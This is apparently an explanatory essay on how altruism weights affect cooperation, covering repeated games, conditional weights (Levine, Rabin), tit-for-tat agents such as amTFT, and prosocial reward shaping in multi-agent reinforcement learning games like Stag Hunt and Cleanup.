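Selfish players can often cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can threaten to stop cooperating if the other defects. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who defects gains 2 at once and then, if both defect from then on, loses 2 in every later round. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, two selfish players can sustain cooperation when δ is at least 1/2.

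If an altruist with a weight of 1/2 replaces one of them, that weight exceeds the game's fear threshold of 1/4, so in any single round the altruist would rather cooperate with a defector than carry out the threat. A selfish partner who knows this defects every round. The partner gets 5 and the altruist gets 0, so joint welfare is 5 instead of the 6 that two selfish players could have had. If both players are patient enough, more elaborate plans can restore cooperation, for instance by making the altruist suffer for failing to punish.

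In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) challenge the view that altruism always helps families. They argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. They also argue that an altruist may do something undesirable now to discourage exploitation later. For example, a parent might tie up money in a house that is hard to sell to have less to give away.

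Altruists are also less tempted to betray anyone, so the overall effect could be positive or negative. Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, uses a story about an island to compare the two effects. One at a time, people finish a beer and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it makes the neighbour worse off by 1 and the thrower better off by some amount below 1, which varies from turn to turn. Anyone who throws a bottle becomes the target of everyone who finishes a beer afterwards.

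More altruism has three effects on this island. It makes people less tempted to throw bottles (the temptation effect) and less willing to throw them at an offender (the willingness effect). It also makes being a target matter less to the offender, who values the walk that each thrower saves (the severity effect).

A simple version of the model shows how these effects combine. Let the saving be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and suppose that people punish an offender only when they would have wanted to throw the bottle anyway, which is when the saving is above α. The greatest temptation is worth almost 1 − α. In each later round, the chance that the offender gets a bottle is also 1 − α, and each bottle costs the offender 1 − α(1 + α)/2, where (1 + α)/2 is the average saving of those who throw. The two factors of 1 − α cancel out, and nobody ever litters if

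δ ≥ 2/(4 − α − α²).

| Altruism weight | Smallest δ that keeps the island free of litter |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

In this version, the weaker temptation exactly offsets the rarer punishment, so the severity effect makes altruists more prone to litter. With δ = 0.8, selfish islanders never litter, but islanders with a weight of 0.9 sometimes do. Punishments are harsher if people also throw bottles at an offender when they would rather walk to the bin. Povey shows that these harsher punishments keep the island clean at some higher altruism weights, but that for any δ below one, they fail at some weight close to one.

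The damage is small at such high weights. If islanders with a weight of 0.9 ignored punishment and threw a bottle whenever they felt like it, the average loss in joint welfare would be 0.005 per turn, compared with 0.5 for selfish islanders who did the same. At a weight of one, nobody litters, with or without punishment. Moderate altruism among people who aren't very patient is therefore more worrying. With δ = 0.55, this form of punishment keeps the island clean if islanders are selfish, but it no longer works at α = 0.5, and the average loss can reach 0.125 per turn.

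### When people enjoy punishing

People also punish free riders when they have nothing to gain from it. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) cites an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which the game was played only once and punishing cost the punisher as much as it cost the target. Punishment could neither change later behaviour nor narrow the payoff gap, yet 60% of cooperators punished defectors.

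Their model builds this motive into a public goods game. Each of n people chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which costs them e²/2 and gives everyone in the group, including themselves, v × e. They then see each other's efforts and can pay to hurt one another. Doing s units of harm costs the punisher s²/2. Each person puts a weight of

a + r × (2e − 1)

on the average of the others' payoffs, where e is the effort of the person whose payoff it is. Here a is unconditional altruism and r is the strength of reciprocity. Someone who contributes nothing gets a weight of a − r, which is negative if r is larger than a, so the others are willing to pay to hurt them.

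Punishment stops once this weight reaches zero, that is, at an effort of

1/2 − a/(2r).

The more altruistic the group is, the less effort it takes to escape punishment. Over a range of altruism levels, everyone contributes just enough to escape it, so contributions fall as altruism rises. The table shows an example with ten people, v = 0.2 and r = 0.5.

| Altruism a, on the others' average | Weight per person, a/9 | Effort | Payoff per person |
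|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.067 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.38 | 0.68 |

At a = 0.3, people contribute 0.2, the same as selfish people who never punish. Above a = 0.3, contributions rise again because people value the benefit to others and so contribute more than they need to escape punishment. Even at a = 1, the model's upper limit, the group does worse than it would with no unconditional altruism.

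Hwang and Bowles prove that such a range exists whenever r is above zero and 2 × r × v is below one. The range ends at a = r(1 − 2v) and is wider when reciprocity is stronger. They extend the result to groups that also contain selfish people, as long as more than a quarter of members are altruistic reciprocators and some further conditions hold.

The harmful range is narrow, however, when the weight is measured per person. The model assumes that r is at most one and that v is above 1/n, which makes full effort best for the group. Under these assumptions, effort starts to rise again before the weight on each other person reaches 1/6. In a group of two, only reductions in spite can lower contributions. If a could exceed one in the example, a per-person weight of 1/6 would bring effort back to 0.5, and a weight of 0.39 would be enough for everyone to contribute fully. The model therefore shows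 a risk for slightly altruistic groups that depend on punishment, but it gives no reason to expect harm from strong altruism.

The evidence that altruists punish less is modest. In a study of American students that Hwang and Bowles cite, students who were one standard deviation more altruistic spent, on average, 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. Russian adults who contributed more to the public good punished low contributors less, even after controlling for how much others gave. Neither result shows that weaker punishment reduced contributions.

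The conclusion also depends on why people punish. If they punish to change a free rider's behaviour, altruism could make them punish more, because everyone else in the group benefits too. Anger on behalf of the victims could have the same effect. In groups that reward high contributors instead of punishing low ones, more altruism can't reduce contributions.

### When it pays to be a known altruist

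In these examples, the partner knows about the altruist's weight and takes advantage of it. Sometimes the partner's knowledge helps the altruist instead. Suppose two people each choose an effort, and

payoff = own effort × (10 + k × other's effort − own effort).

If k is positive, each person's effort raises the other's payoff and gives the other a reason to work harder. A negative k reverses both effects. The table shows what happens when an agent with a given weight meets a selfish partner who knows that weight.

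| Agent's altruism weight | Agent's payoff, k = 0.5 | Partner's payoff, k = 0.5 | Agent's payoff, k = −0.5 | Partner's payoff, k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 16.1 | 15.6 |
| 0 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 1/3 | 44.6 | 46.5 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 42.9 | 51.0 | 14.3 | 18.4 |

When k = 0.5, a moderate altruist earns slightly more than a selfish agent would. The partner expects the altruist to work hard and therefore works harder too, and the altruist gains more from this than it loses through its own extra effort. The weight acts as a commitment that a selfish agent couldn't credibly make. Most of the benefit goes to the partner, however, and an agent with a weight of 1 ends up worse off than a selfish agent.

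When k = −0.5, a known altruist does less, and its partner takes advantage by doing more. A slightly spiteful agent does better because its partner expects it to do more and therefore does less. In the donation game, being a known altruist brings no benefit because a selfish partner defects whatever it expects the altruist to do.

Economists have used this effect to explain how altruism could survive natural selection. In their models, the payoffs in the original game determine which preferences spread. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* traces the argument to Bester and Güth, who found in 1998 that altruism is evolutionarily stable when each agent's action benefits the other. A preference is evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different preference can't do better than the existing population.

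In the example with k = 0.5, the stable weight is 1/3. Two agents with that weight get 46.9 each, while a selfish newcomer who meets one of them gets 46.5. Two agents with a weight of one would get 50 each, but a population of them isn't stable, because a selfish newcomer would get 51.

Bolle (2000), in a reply titled *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, and Possajennikov (2000) extended the model to actions that harm the other agent, and found that spite can then be stable. In the example with k = −0.5, the stable weight is −0.2, and everyone gets 15.6 instead of the 16 they would get if all were selfish. The commitment argument therefore supports altruism only in some kinds of interaction. *What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) gives a much more general version of the argument. In almost every game, and for almost any way of distorting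 a player's payoffs, some amount of distortion benefits the player. Whether altruism or spite is useful depends on the game.

### When nobody can see the weight

The commitment works only if the partner can see the weight. Suppose a selfish newcomer joins the population with a weight of 1/3 and looks like everyone else. The others work as hard as they would with another altruist, so the newcomer gets 47.3, while they get 46.9 with each other. Selfish agents therefore spread. A lone altruist in a selfish population gets 44.1, less than the 44.4 that selfish agents get with each other, because its partners don't know that they should work harder.

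Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, prove that if nobody can observe anyone else's preferences and the population splits into many small groups to play, selfish preferences are stable against small numbers of newcomers in essentially any standard environment. In many environments, selfish preferences also take over from any starting point. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) reach a similar conclusion about hidden preferences.

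Free riders can also spread indirectly. Hwang and Bowles describe a population whose members contribute and punish free riders. Unconditional altruists can replace these punishers because altruists enjoy the same cooperation without the burden of punishing. Once the punishers are gone, free riders exploit the altruists and take over.

These results depend on who meets whom. Ok and Vega-Redondo's conclusion concerns groups that form at random, but agents may meet their own kind more often than by chance, for example because they live near relatives. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, show that a partly moral preference can then be stable even if other agents can't see it. An agent with this preference maximises a weighted average of its own payoff and the payoff it would get if everyone acted as it does. It isn't an altruist, since it doesn't count anyone else's payoff. But in the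 donation game it cooperates whatever its partner does if the weight on the moral part is above 1/3, so a constant defector can exploit it in the same way.

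## Does it help to make the weight depend on the partner's conduct?

A selfish partner can exploit an altruist with a fixed weight because the altruist won't carry out a threat to punish. Suppose instead that the altruist's weight in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 drops permanently from 1/2 to zero once the partner defects. Defecting is then the altruist's best reply, so the threat is as credible as a selfish player's, and a patient enough partner will cooperate.

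A *conditional weight* is an altruism weight that rises or falls with the partner's conduct or apparent intentions. Economists have proposed several kinds to explain how people behave, and AI researchers have built similar rules into learning agents.

### A weight that depends on the partner's weight

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each person a base weight between −1 and 1. The weight that the person places on a particular partner is

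(own base weight + λ × partner's base weight) / (1 + λ),

where λ, a number from 0 to 1, is how much the partner's attitude matters. At λ = 0 this is a fixed weight. The table shows an agent with a base weight of 0.3 and λ = 0.5 who can pay $1 to give a partner $4, which takes a weight of at least 0.25.

| Partner's base weight | Agent's weight on the partner | Does the agent help? |
|---|---|---|
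| 0.3 (equally altruistic) | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0 (selfish) | 0.2 | No |
| −0.9 (spiteful) | −0.1 | No |

In this model, conduct matters only as evidence of what the partner is like. A greedy offer lowers the weight because it suggests that the person who made it is spiteful.

Levine estimated the weights from 130 offers in the final round of ultimatum games that Roth and colleagues had run in four countries. Of the proposers, 28% demanded about $5 of the $10 for themselves, 52% about $6, and 20% about $7 or more. Levine treated these groups as altruistic, normal and spiteful types, and assumed that the responders came from the same population.

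About 65% of responders accepted the highest demands. If every altruist accepted and every spiteful responder refused, some normal responders must have accepted and others refused, so the two options must have been equally good for them. Accepting gave the responder $3 and the proposer $7, while refusing gave both nothing, so the options are equally good when the responder's weight on the proposer's money is −3/7, or about −0.43.

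A fixed weight can't explain these figures. Someone who put a weight of −0.43 on everybody would also demand $7 as a proposer, even given the higher risk of refusal, but the normal type demanded $6. With a conditional weight, the normal type is this hostile only to spiteful proposers. Levine tried several other distributions of fixed weights, and none fitted.

The ultimatum data allow any λ in a range whose outer limits are 0.22 and 0.58, and Levine chose 0.45. They say little about how altruistic the altruists are, so he took that from the last move of a centipede game. There, 18% of players gave up $1.60 so that the other player would get $5.60 more, which implies a weight of about 0.29. Together, the estimates give these weights:

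| Type | Share of people | Weight on an altruist | Weight on a normal partner | Weight on a spiteful partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28% | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 |
| Normal | 52% | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 |
| Spiteful | 20% | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 |

Levine then tested the numbers on choices he hadn't used to fit them. In the earlier moves of the centipede game, players' choices cost them an average of 1.5 cents per game by the standard of his model, compared with 14.5 cents by the standard of selfishness. In four versions of a public goods game, the model predicts that 0%, 0%, 28% and 28% of people will contribute. Actual contributions were 0%, 7%, 29% and 24% of the maximum. (Levine's published cutoffs for contributing are about 0.09 lower than his formula implies, apparently because they omit the other players' expected spite, but the correct cutoffs lead to the same predictions.)

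But the amount of spite is hard to believe. According to the table, 72% of people would pay to make an average stranger lose money. But in the Spanish experiment described earlier, where people could set a stranger's payoff at no cost to themselves, 74% chose the maximum. Levine acknowledges that another experiment found very little spite in a game where players couldn't respond to each other, and that his model wrongly predicts no gifts in dictator games. He takes the missing spite as a sign that people retaliate against what a partner has done, not only against what those actions reveal about the partner.

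### Judging intentions

Rabin, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), models this kind of retaliation. People want to help those who are helping them and hurt those who are hurting them. A player's kindness is measured by how much they choose to give the other player, compared with what they could have given. In a prisoner's dilemma, kindness is 1/2 for cooperating and −1/2 for defecting. Leaving out a term that the player can't affect,

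utility = own payoff + partner's kindness × own kindness.

If both players expect cooperation in the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating adds 1/2 to a player's utility through the kindness term but lowers the player's payoff by 2, so the player defects. If every payoff is a quarter as large, the loss falls to 1/2 and cooperating is just worthwhile. The table shows the kindness term as an altruism weight.

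| What the player expects from the partner | Weight at full stakes | Weight at quarter stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Defection | −0.13 | −0.50 |

At quarter stakes, the weight on a cooperator equals the game's greed threshold of 2/3. Mutual cooperation is then a *fairness equilibrium*, in which each player's choice is best given their beliefs and those beliefs are correct. Mutual defection is also a fairness equilibrium, whatever the stakes, because self-interest and resentment both give players reason to defect. A fixed weight above 2/3 would have ruled out mutual defection.

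More generally, Rabin shows that when payoffs are small, the fairness equilibria are roughly the outcomes in which the players both help or both hurt each other as much as they can. When payoffs are large, the fairness equilibria are roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria.

The weight depends on beliefs because the same action can be kind or unkind. If someone goes to the cinema thinking you are waiting at a restaurant, they are standing you up, but they are meeting you if they think you are at the cinema. A partner who had no alternative to cooperating has a kindness of zero, so their cooperation gives the agent no reason to reciprocate. Levine objects that models like this are complicated and require a definition of a fair payoff for every game, whereas his requires only an opinion about whether the partner is a nice person.

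Charness and Rabin found in their experiments that people were less willing to sacrifice for a fair outcome when the other person was unwilling to do so, and that they sometimes punished unfair behaviour. A weight that falls to zero is enough to stop an agent from making sacrifices for a partner who never reciprocates, but only a negative weight makes an agent accept a loss to hurt someone when it has nothing to gain.

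### Tit-for-tat for learning agents

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat is harder to use in a video game, where no single button means "defect". *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces a version for such games called approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT).

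They train two policies by having agents play against copies of themselves. For the selfish policy, each agent's reward is its own payoff. For the cooperative policy, it is the sum of both payoffs, which amounts to an altruism weight of one. The finished agent switches between these policies during a single game:

1. It starts with the cooperative policy.
2. Whenever the partner departs from the cooperative policy, the agent simulates the rest of the game with the partner's actual move and with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's payoff is the partner's debit.
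3. If the total debit passes a threshold, the agent uses the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. The agent then returns to the cooperative policy, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner's defection creates a debit of 2, and each round of mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 2. Two rounds of punishment therefore take away twice what the partner gained by defecting.

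Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that a fully informed partner does best by cooperating whenever the agent does, provided that the partner would lose more, after discounting, from a permanent end to cooperation than it could gain from any single deviation. They assume exact policies and no noise. They also assume that all cooperative policies work together equally well and that the selfish policies are still an equilibrium when the agents use them for a limited time.

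They tested the method in Coins, a game in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The table shows average total payoffs, with the agent's first.

| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68, 68 | −56, 109 | 68, 68 |
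| Always selfish | 109, −56 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| amTFT | 69, 65 | −14, 32 | 63, 63 |

Against amTFT, a partner gets 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting, so it no longer gains by defecting. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against each of these three, it learned to cooperate only with amTFT. They could not repeat this in a second game, based on Pong, because the training was unstable.

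### Judging by results

amTFT has to see the partner's moves and predict their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, propose an agent that needs neither. It uses the same two kinds of policy but looks only at its own reward. It cooperates while its average reward so far is above

(1 − s) × average reward if both cooperate + s × average reward when cooperating with a defector,

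where s is a small allowance for bad luck. A partner who has fallen out of favour can speed up a reconciliation by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

The method has two long-run guarantees. If the partner always cooperates, both players get the full cooperative reward. If the partner's policy keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner gets no more than it would from mutual defection. Both require average rewards to converge regardless of where the game starts, and neither covers a partner who wants to harm the agent rather than profit from it.

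A partner can also exploit the agent while keeping the agent's average payoff just above the threshold. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and s = 0.1, the threshold is 2.7. A partner who defects in slightly less than a tenth of rounds keeps the agent's average above 2.7 and gets almost 3.2 per round, compared with 3 for always cooperating. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect 112 times in a row before the agent stopped cooperating.

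Peysakhovich and Lerer tested the agent in Fishery, where two players on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. A young fish is worth 1, but if a player lets it swim across, it matures and is worth 3 to the other player. The agent cooperated with cooperators and quickly limited its losses against defectors.

They also compared it with amTFT in two versions of Pong. In both, a player who scores a point gets a reward of 1. The other player loses 2 in the standard version and has a 10% chance of losing 20 in the risky version. The table shows how much less each agent got against a defector than it would have by defecting too, and how much a partner gained by cooperating with it instead of defecting.

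| Agent | Loss to a defector, standard | Partner's gain from cooperating, standard | Loss to a defector, risky | Partner's gain from cooperating, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 18.4 | −12.3 | 23.6 | −12.8 |
| amTFT | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Results only | 4.6 | 3.3 | 12.2 | −5.7 |

In the standard version, judging by results works as well as amTFT and takes much less computation. In the risky version, many defections do no visible harm for a while, so a partner can gain by cheating. But amTFT did worse when paired with another amTFT agent in both versions (−3.6 compared with −0.2 in the risky one), probably because it sometimes mistook clumsy play for cheating.

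People seem to judge others by results more than they should. Peysakhovich and Lerer cite an experiment by Cushman and colleagues in which one person chose between a die that usually produced an even split of some money and a die that usually didn't. The other participants' reactions depended heavily on how the die landed rather than on which die the person had chosen. This is a problem for Rabin's model, in which only the choice of die should matter.

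### A learning rule that watches the gap

A rule can also react to exploitation without judging the partner at all. In McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, two players repeatedly try small random changes to their strategies. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. The alternative, fairness-mediated team learning, sometimes keeps a change if it raises joint welfare and sometimes if it narrows the gap between the two payoffs. The chance of using joint welfare is

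exp(−gap² / 2σ²),

where σ is the learner's tolerance for inequality. With σ = 0.1, the learner considers joint welfare 61% of the time when the gap is 0.1, but only 1% of the time when it is 0.3. In the terms used here, a learner who is behind switches between an altruism weight of 1 and a weight of −1.

In a donation game where a player who helps loses 1 point and the other player gains 2, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6% of runs. If just one of them used the alternative rule, most runs ended in mutual cooperation, even when both players started by always defecting. Their payoffs are equal when both defect, so the player using the alternative rule tries to raise joint welfare and sometimes cooperates. It can then learn a strategy that rewards its partner for cooperating, and the selfish partner learns to cooperate for its own benefit.

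The rule needs both parts. A selfish partner exploits a learner that considers only joint welfare, and a learner that considers only the payoff gap ends up with equal but low payoffs.

McAvoy and colleagues then let successful learning rules spread through a population. Selfish learning won if players had fewer than about 20 chances to revise their strategies, but team learning took over from any starting point if they had more than about 60. A selfish learner never earned less than the team learner it was paired with, but team learning still spread because team learners earned more than a selfish learner would have in their place. The results are less favourable to team learning in some games where the best outcome is to take turns, since selfish learners already reach a high joint welfare there. McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ separately for each game, although they report similar results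 with a single value.

They found some support for the rule in an earlier experiment, in which people played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. One program was generous, and another was designed to earn more than the person playing it. Against either program, people who cooperated more gained a third of a cent for every cent the program gained, so anyone with a fixed weight above −1/3 should have learned to cooperate. Cooperation started at 31% against both programs. It rose to 85% against the generous one but only to 33% against the other.

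This is good evidence against a fixed weight, though each group had only 16 people. It doesn't show that participants were reacting to the partner's conduct, since people who dislike having less than their partner would have done the same.

### Does the repair work?

Conditional weights greatly reduce exploitation. Over 100 rounds of the $1-for-$3 donation game with a partner who never pays, an agent that helps until its partner refuses loses $1 instead of $100. But the agent has to work out what its partner is like, and partners have a reason to mislead it.

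Levine's own calculations show how little conduct can reveal. With his estimates, even a spiteful player should pass on the first move of the centipede game, because this earns 16 cents more than ending it. The ultimatum game also has equilibria in which everyone demands $7, or everyone demands $8, so that a demand gives away nothing about who made it. (A later section covers the general problem of inferring weights from behaviour.)

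Caution can also prevent altruists from helping each other. Suppose that some people have a base weight of 0.3, the rest are selfish, and λ is 0.5. In a single $1-for-$4 donation game between strangers, the altruists help only if they make up at least half of the population. With a fixed weight of 0.3, they would always help. The usual solution is to trust the partner at first, as tit-for-tat and both Lerer–Peysakhovich agents do. This works well if the players meet often enough that the early losses don't matter.

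Mistakes are a more serious problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns exploiting each other until another mistake occurs, and joint welfare falls from 6 to 5 per round. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested an agent that stopped cooperating for good as soon as its partner made a move that its own cooperative policy wouldn't have made. Two of these agents got 2 each in Coins, no better than two selfish ones, because agents can cooperate equally well without making identical moves.

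amTFT largely avoids this by ignoring moves that bring the partner no gain, tolerating small debits and ending each punishment after a set time. That explains its score of 63 with its own kind. The tolerance has a price, though, since a higher threshold for punishment also leaves more room for cheating.

Punishment also reduces joint welfare if the partner never changes its behavior. Against a constant defector in Coins, joint welfare is 53 with an unconditional cooperator but only 18 with amTFT. Conditional cooperation is therefore better for joint welfare only if enough partners respond to incentives, as the selfish learner in Coins did.

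Finally, a conditional weight makes it harder to say which of two agents is more cooperative, because the answer can depend on the partner. Suppose Ann has a base weight of 0.3 and λ = 0.5, while Ben has a fixed weight of 0.26. In the $1-for-$4 game, Ben helps everyone and Ann helps only other altruists. Yet Ann would give up more than Ben would to help a fellow altruist.

Levine's model gives everyone the same λ, so a person with a higher base weight puts a higher weight on any given partner, and a single number still ranks people. If λ differs between people, describing an agent takes at least two numbers. Describing an amTFT agent takes the whole rule for when to punish and when to forgive.

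## What happens when learning agents are trained on each other's rewards?

Researchers give a learning agent an altruism weight by changing the reward it learns from. This method, prosocial reward shaping, has four steps when there are two agents:

1. Both agents act, and the environment gives each of them a payoff.
2. The training program replaces each agent's payoff with its utility, (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff, where w is the prosocial share.
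3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm treats this utility as the reward, and makes actions that led to high utility more likely in future.
4. The researchers judge the result by the original payoffs.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point by taking a coin and its partner loses 2. With w = 1/2, the agent's training reward is −0.5, so it learns to leave the coin alone. Unlike potential-based shaping, weighting the partner's reward changes what the agent is trying to achieve. The weight is used only during training. The finished agent chooses actions from what it observes and doesn't need to know anyone's payoff.

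### One altruist in a Stag Hunt

The equilibria of the transformed game show where learning can settle, but not which equilibrium the agents will reach. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied this question in Stag Hunts. Each player gets h if both hunt and m if both forage. If only one hunts, the hunter gets g and the forager gets c, where h > c ≥ m > g. A player should hunt if it thinks the other will hunt with a probability above

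[(m − g) − w(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

A higher w lowers this threshold. In the first experiments, h was 2 and both c and m were 1. If hunting alone gives a reward of −2, a selfish player must be 75% sure that the other will hunt, while a player with w = 1/2 (an altruism weight of 1) must be only 37.5% sure. The altruist is more willing to hunt because, if it foraged, a partner who hunted would face the stag alone.

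If both players start above their thresholds, they both hunt, and seeing each other hunt makes them more confident. If both start below, they settle on foraging. The starting points that lead to an equilibrium are its *basin of attraction*. The table gives the size of each basin when g = −2 and each player's initial belief is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%.

| Players | Both end up hunting | Both end up foraging | Depends on how they learn |
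|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% | 38% |
| One selfish, one with a weight of 1 | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Both with a weight of 1 | 39% | 14% | 47% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the basin for hunting grows with either player's w, and that hunting becomes the only stable outcome once either player's w reaches (m − g)/(c − g), which is the game's fear threshold written as a prosocial share. When c equals m, as in the experiments, this share is 1, so the player would have to ignore its own payoff completely. A lone hunter then does nothing for a partner who forages, so no finite altruism weight can make hunting alone worthwhile. Setting w = 1/2 therefore makes hunting more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

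Peysakhovich and Lerer found the same result in experiments. They trained pairs of agents with a policy gradient method, which adjusts the probability of each action according to the rewards that follow it. Selfish pairs did poorly when hunting alone carried a large penalty. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial. The prosocial agent gained too, because each agent gets 2 from hunting together and 1 from foraging.

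### When one altruist changes little

With five agents, the effect of making one prosocial depended on who played whom. In a star network, where four agents play only with the one in the centre, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When everyone played with everyone else, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

The thresholds explain why. In the star, an outer agent that sees the centre hunt does best to hunt as well. In the full network, one hunter is only a quarter of each other agent's partners. A selfish agent with these payoffs needs at least half of its partners to hunt before hunting is its best choice, even if hunting alone carries no penalty beyond the missed plants (g = 0).

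Prosociality also failed in the weak-link game, where five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and

payoff = A × lowest effort in the group − own effort.

Even with five prosocial agents and a high A, the group rarely coordinated on the best outcome. Working harder than the least hard-working member takes extra effort and benefits nobody, so a player has no reason to be the first to work harder, whatever its altruism weight.

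Peysakhovich and Lerer then trained pairs of agents on four video games with the same tension between a safe policy and a risky one.

| Game | Safe policy | Risky policy | If the partner doesn't cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Collect plants worth 1 | Catch a stag together for 5 each | The lone hunter loses points |
| Ripening plants | Pick young plants for 1 | Wait for mature plants, worth 2 to both | The partner takes the plant first |
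| Escalation | Stop early | Keep stepping onto marked squares together for 1 each | The loss grows with the length of the streak |
| Escalation Pong | Stop early | Keep a rally going for 1 each per hit | The loss grows with the length of the rally |

Prosocial training generally raised payoffs in these games, but one prosocial agent wasn't always enough. It helped in the game with ripening plants, because an agent whose partner waits can easily learn to wait too. It helped little in the Markov Stag Hunt, where the stag chases the nearest agent. Early in training, when agents move at random, the one being chased tends to meet the stag alone, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. When both agents were prosocial, each also had a reason to join the hunt to protect the other.

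In a version of the stag hunt where the stag ran away, agents never learned to hunt, because they almost never happened to reach it at the same moment. An altruism weight makes a good outcome more rewarding, but the agents still have to reach that outcome by chance before they can learn to repeat it.

Peysakhovich and Lerer list three drawbacks of the method. Outside Stag Hunts, a prosocial agent may reach equilibria that are bad for it, for instance by letting a partner exploit it in a social dilemma. Other agents' rewards can add noise that slows learning. And if the partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt, the agent would do better to be selfish.

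### Cleaning a river and sparing apples

Later researchers mostly test social preferences on two games in which selfish agents fail for different reasons. In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but apples stop growing if waste fills a nearby river. Cleaning the river earns no reward and takes an agent away from the apples, so each agent would like the others to do it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does better if everyone holds back. Agents can also fire a beam that reduces another agent's reward.

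*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) trained groups of five agents with Fehr and Schmidt's formula. Because agents receive rewards at different times, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. The baseline agents, which were selfish and trained with a standard learning algorithm called A3C, failed to find good outcomes in either game.

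Aversion to being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues compare to guilt, worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents consistently cleaned and the group collected many more apples. It helped only slightly in Harvest. Aversion to being behind, which they compare to envy, had no benefit in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent was enough to make the group sustainable because it fined the others for eating too much.

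Part of the benefit came from timing. An agent that eats too many apples suffers the consequences much later, which makes the two hard for a learning algorithm to connect. Guilt and envy provide immediate signals. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the signals, the benefit disappeared.

The Harvest result fits poorly with a definition based on altruism, because an agent that is behind and envious has a negative altruism weight, yet it kept the apples growing. The group lost huge amounts to fines in the process. The guilty agents in Cleanup avoided this waste, but others could exploit them, so most of the group had to be guilty.

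### Adding fairness to altruism

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine the two kinds of concern in one formula. For two agents with positive rewards,

utility = [s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where s is the selfishness coefficient and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. At ρ = 1 this is the usual formula with a prosocial share of 1 − s. The formula uses future rewards instead of past ones, so an agent doesn't mistake a partner who will soon earn a lot for one who is badly off.

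The Cleanup experiments used s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. These values give an altruism weight of 2.33 when both agents have the same amount. The weight falls to one only when the other agent has nearly three times as much.

The table shows results for pairs of agents in a hard version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam fails half the time. Utilitarian agents learn from the average of both rewards, which is equivalent to a weight of 1. Wei and colleagues count an agent as a cleaner if it cleans at least 50 times per 1,000-step episode.

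| Agents | Total reward per episode | Equality of rewards (1 = equal) | Runs in which both cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Utilitarian | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |

In every utilitarian run, one agent cleaned and the other ate nearly all the apples. Neither had a reason to object, because an agent with a weight of one values the other's reward as much as its own. The group still did much worse than when both cleaned.

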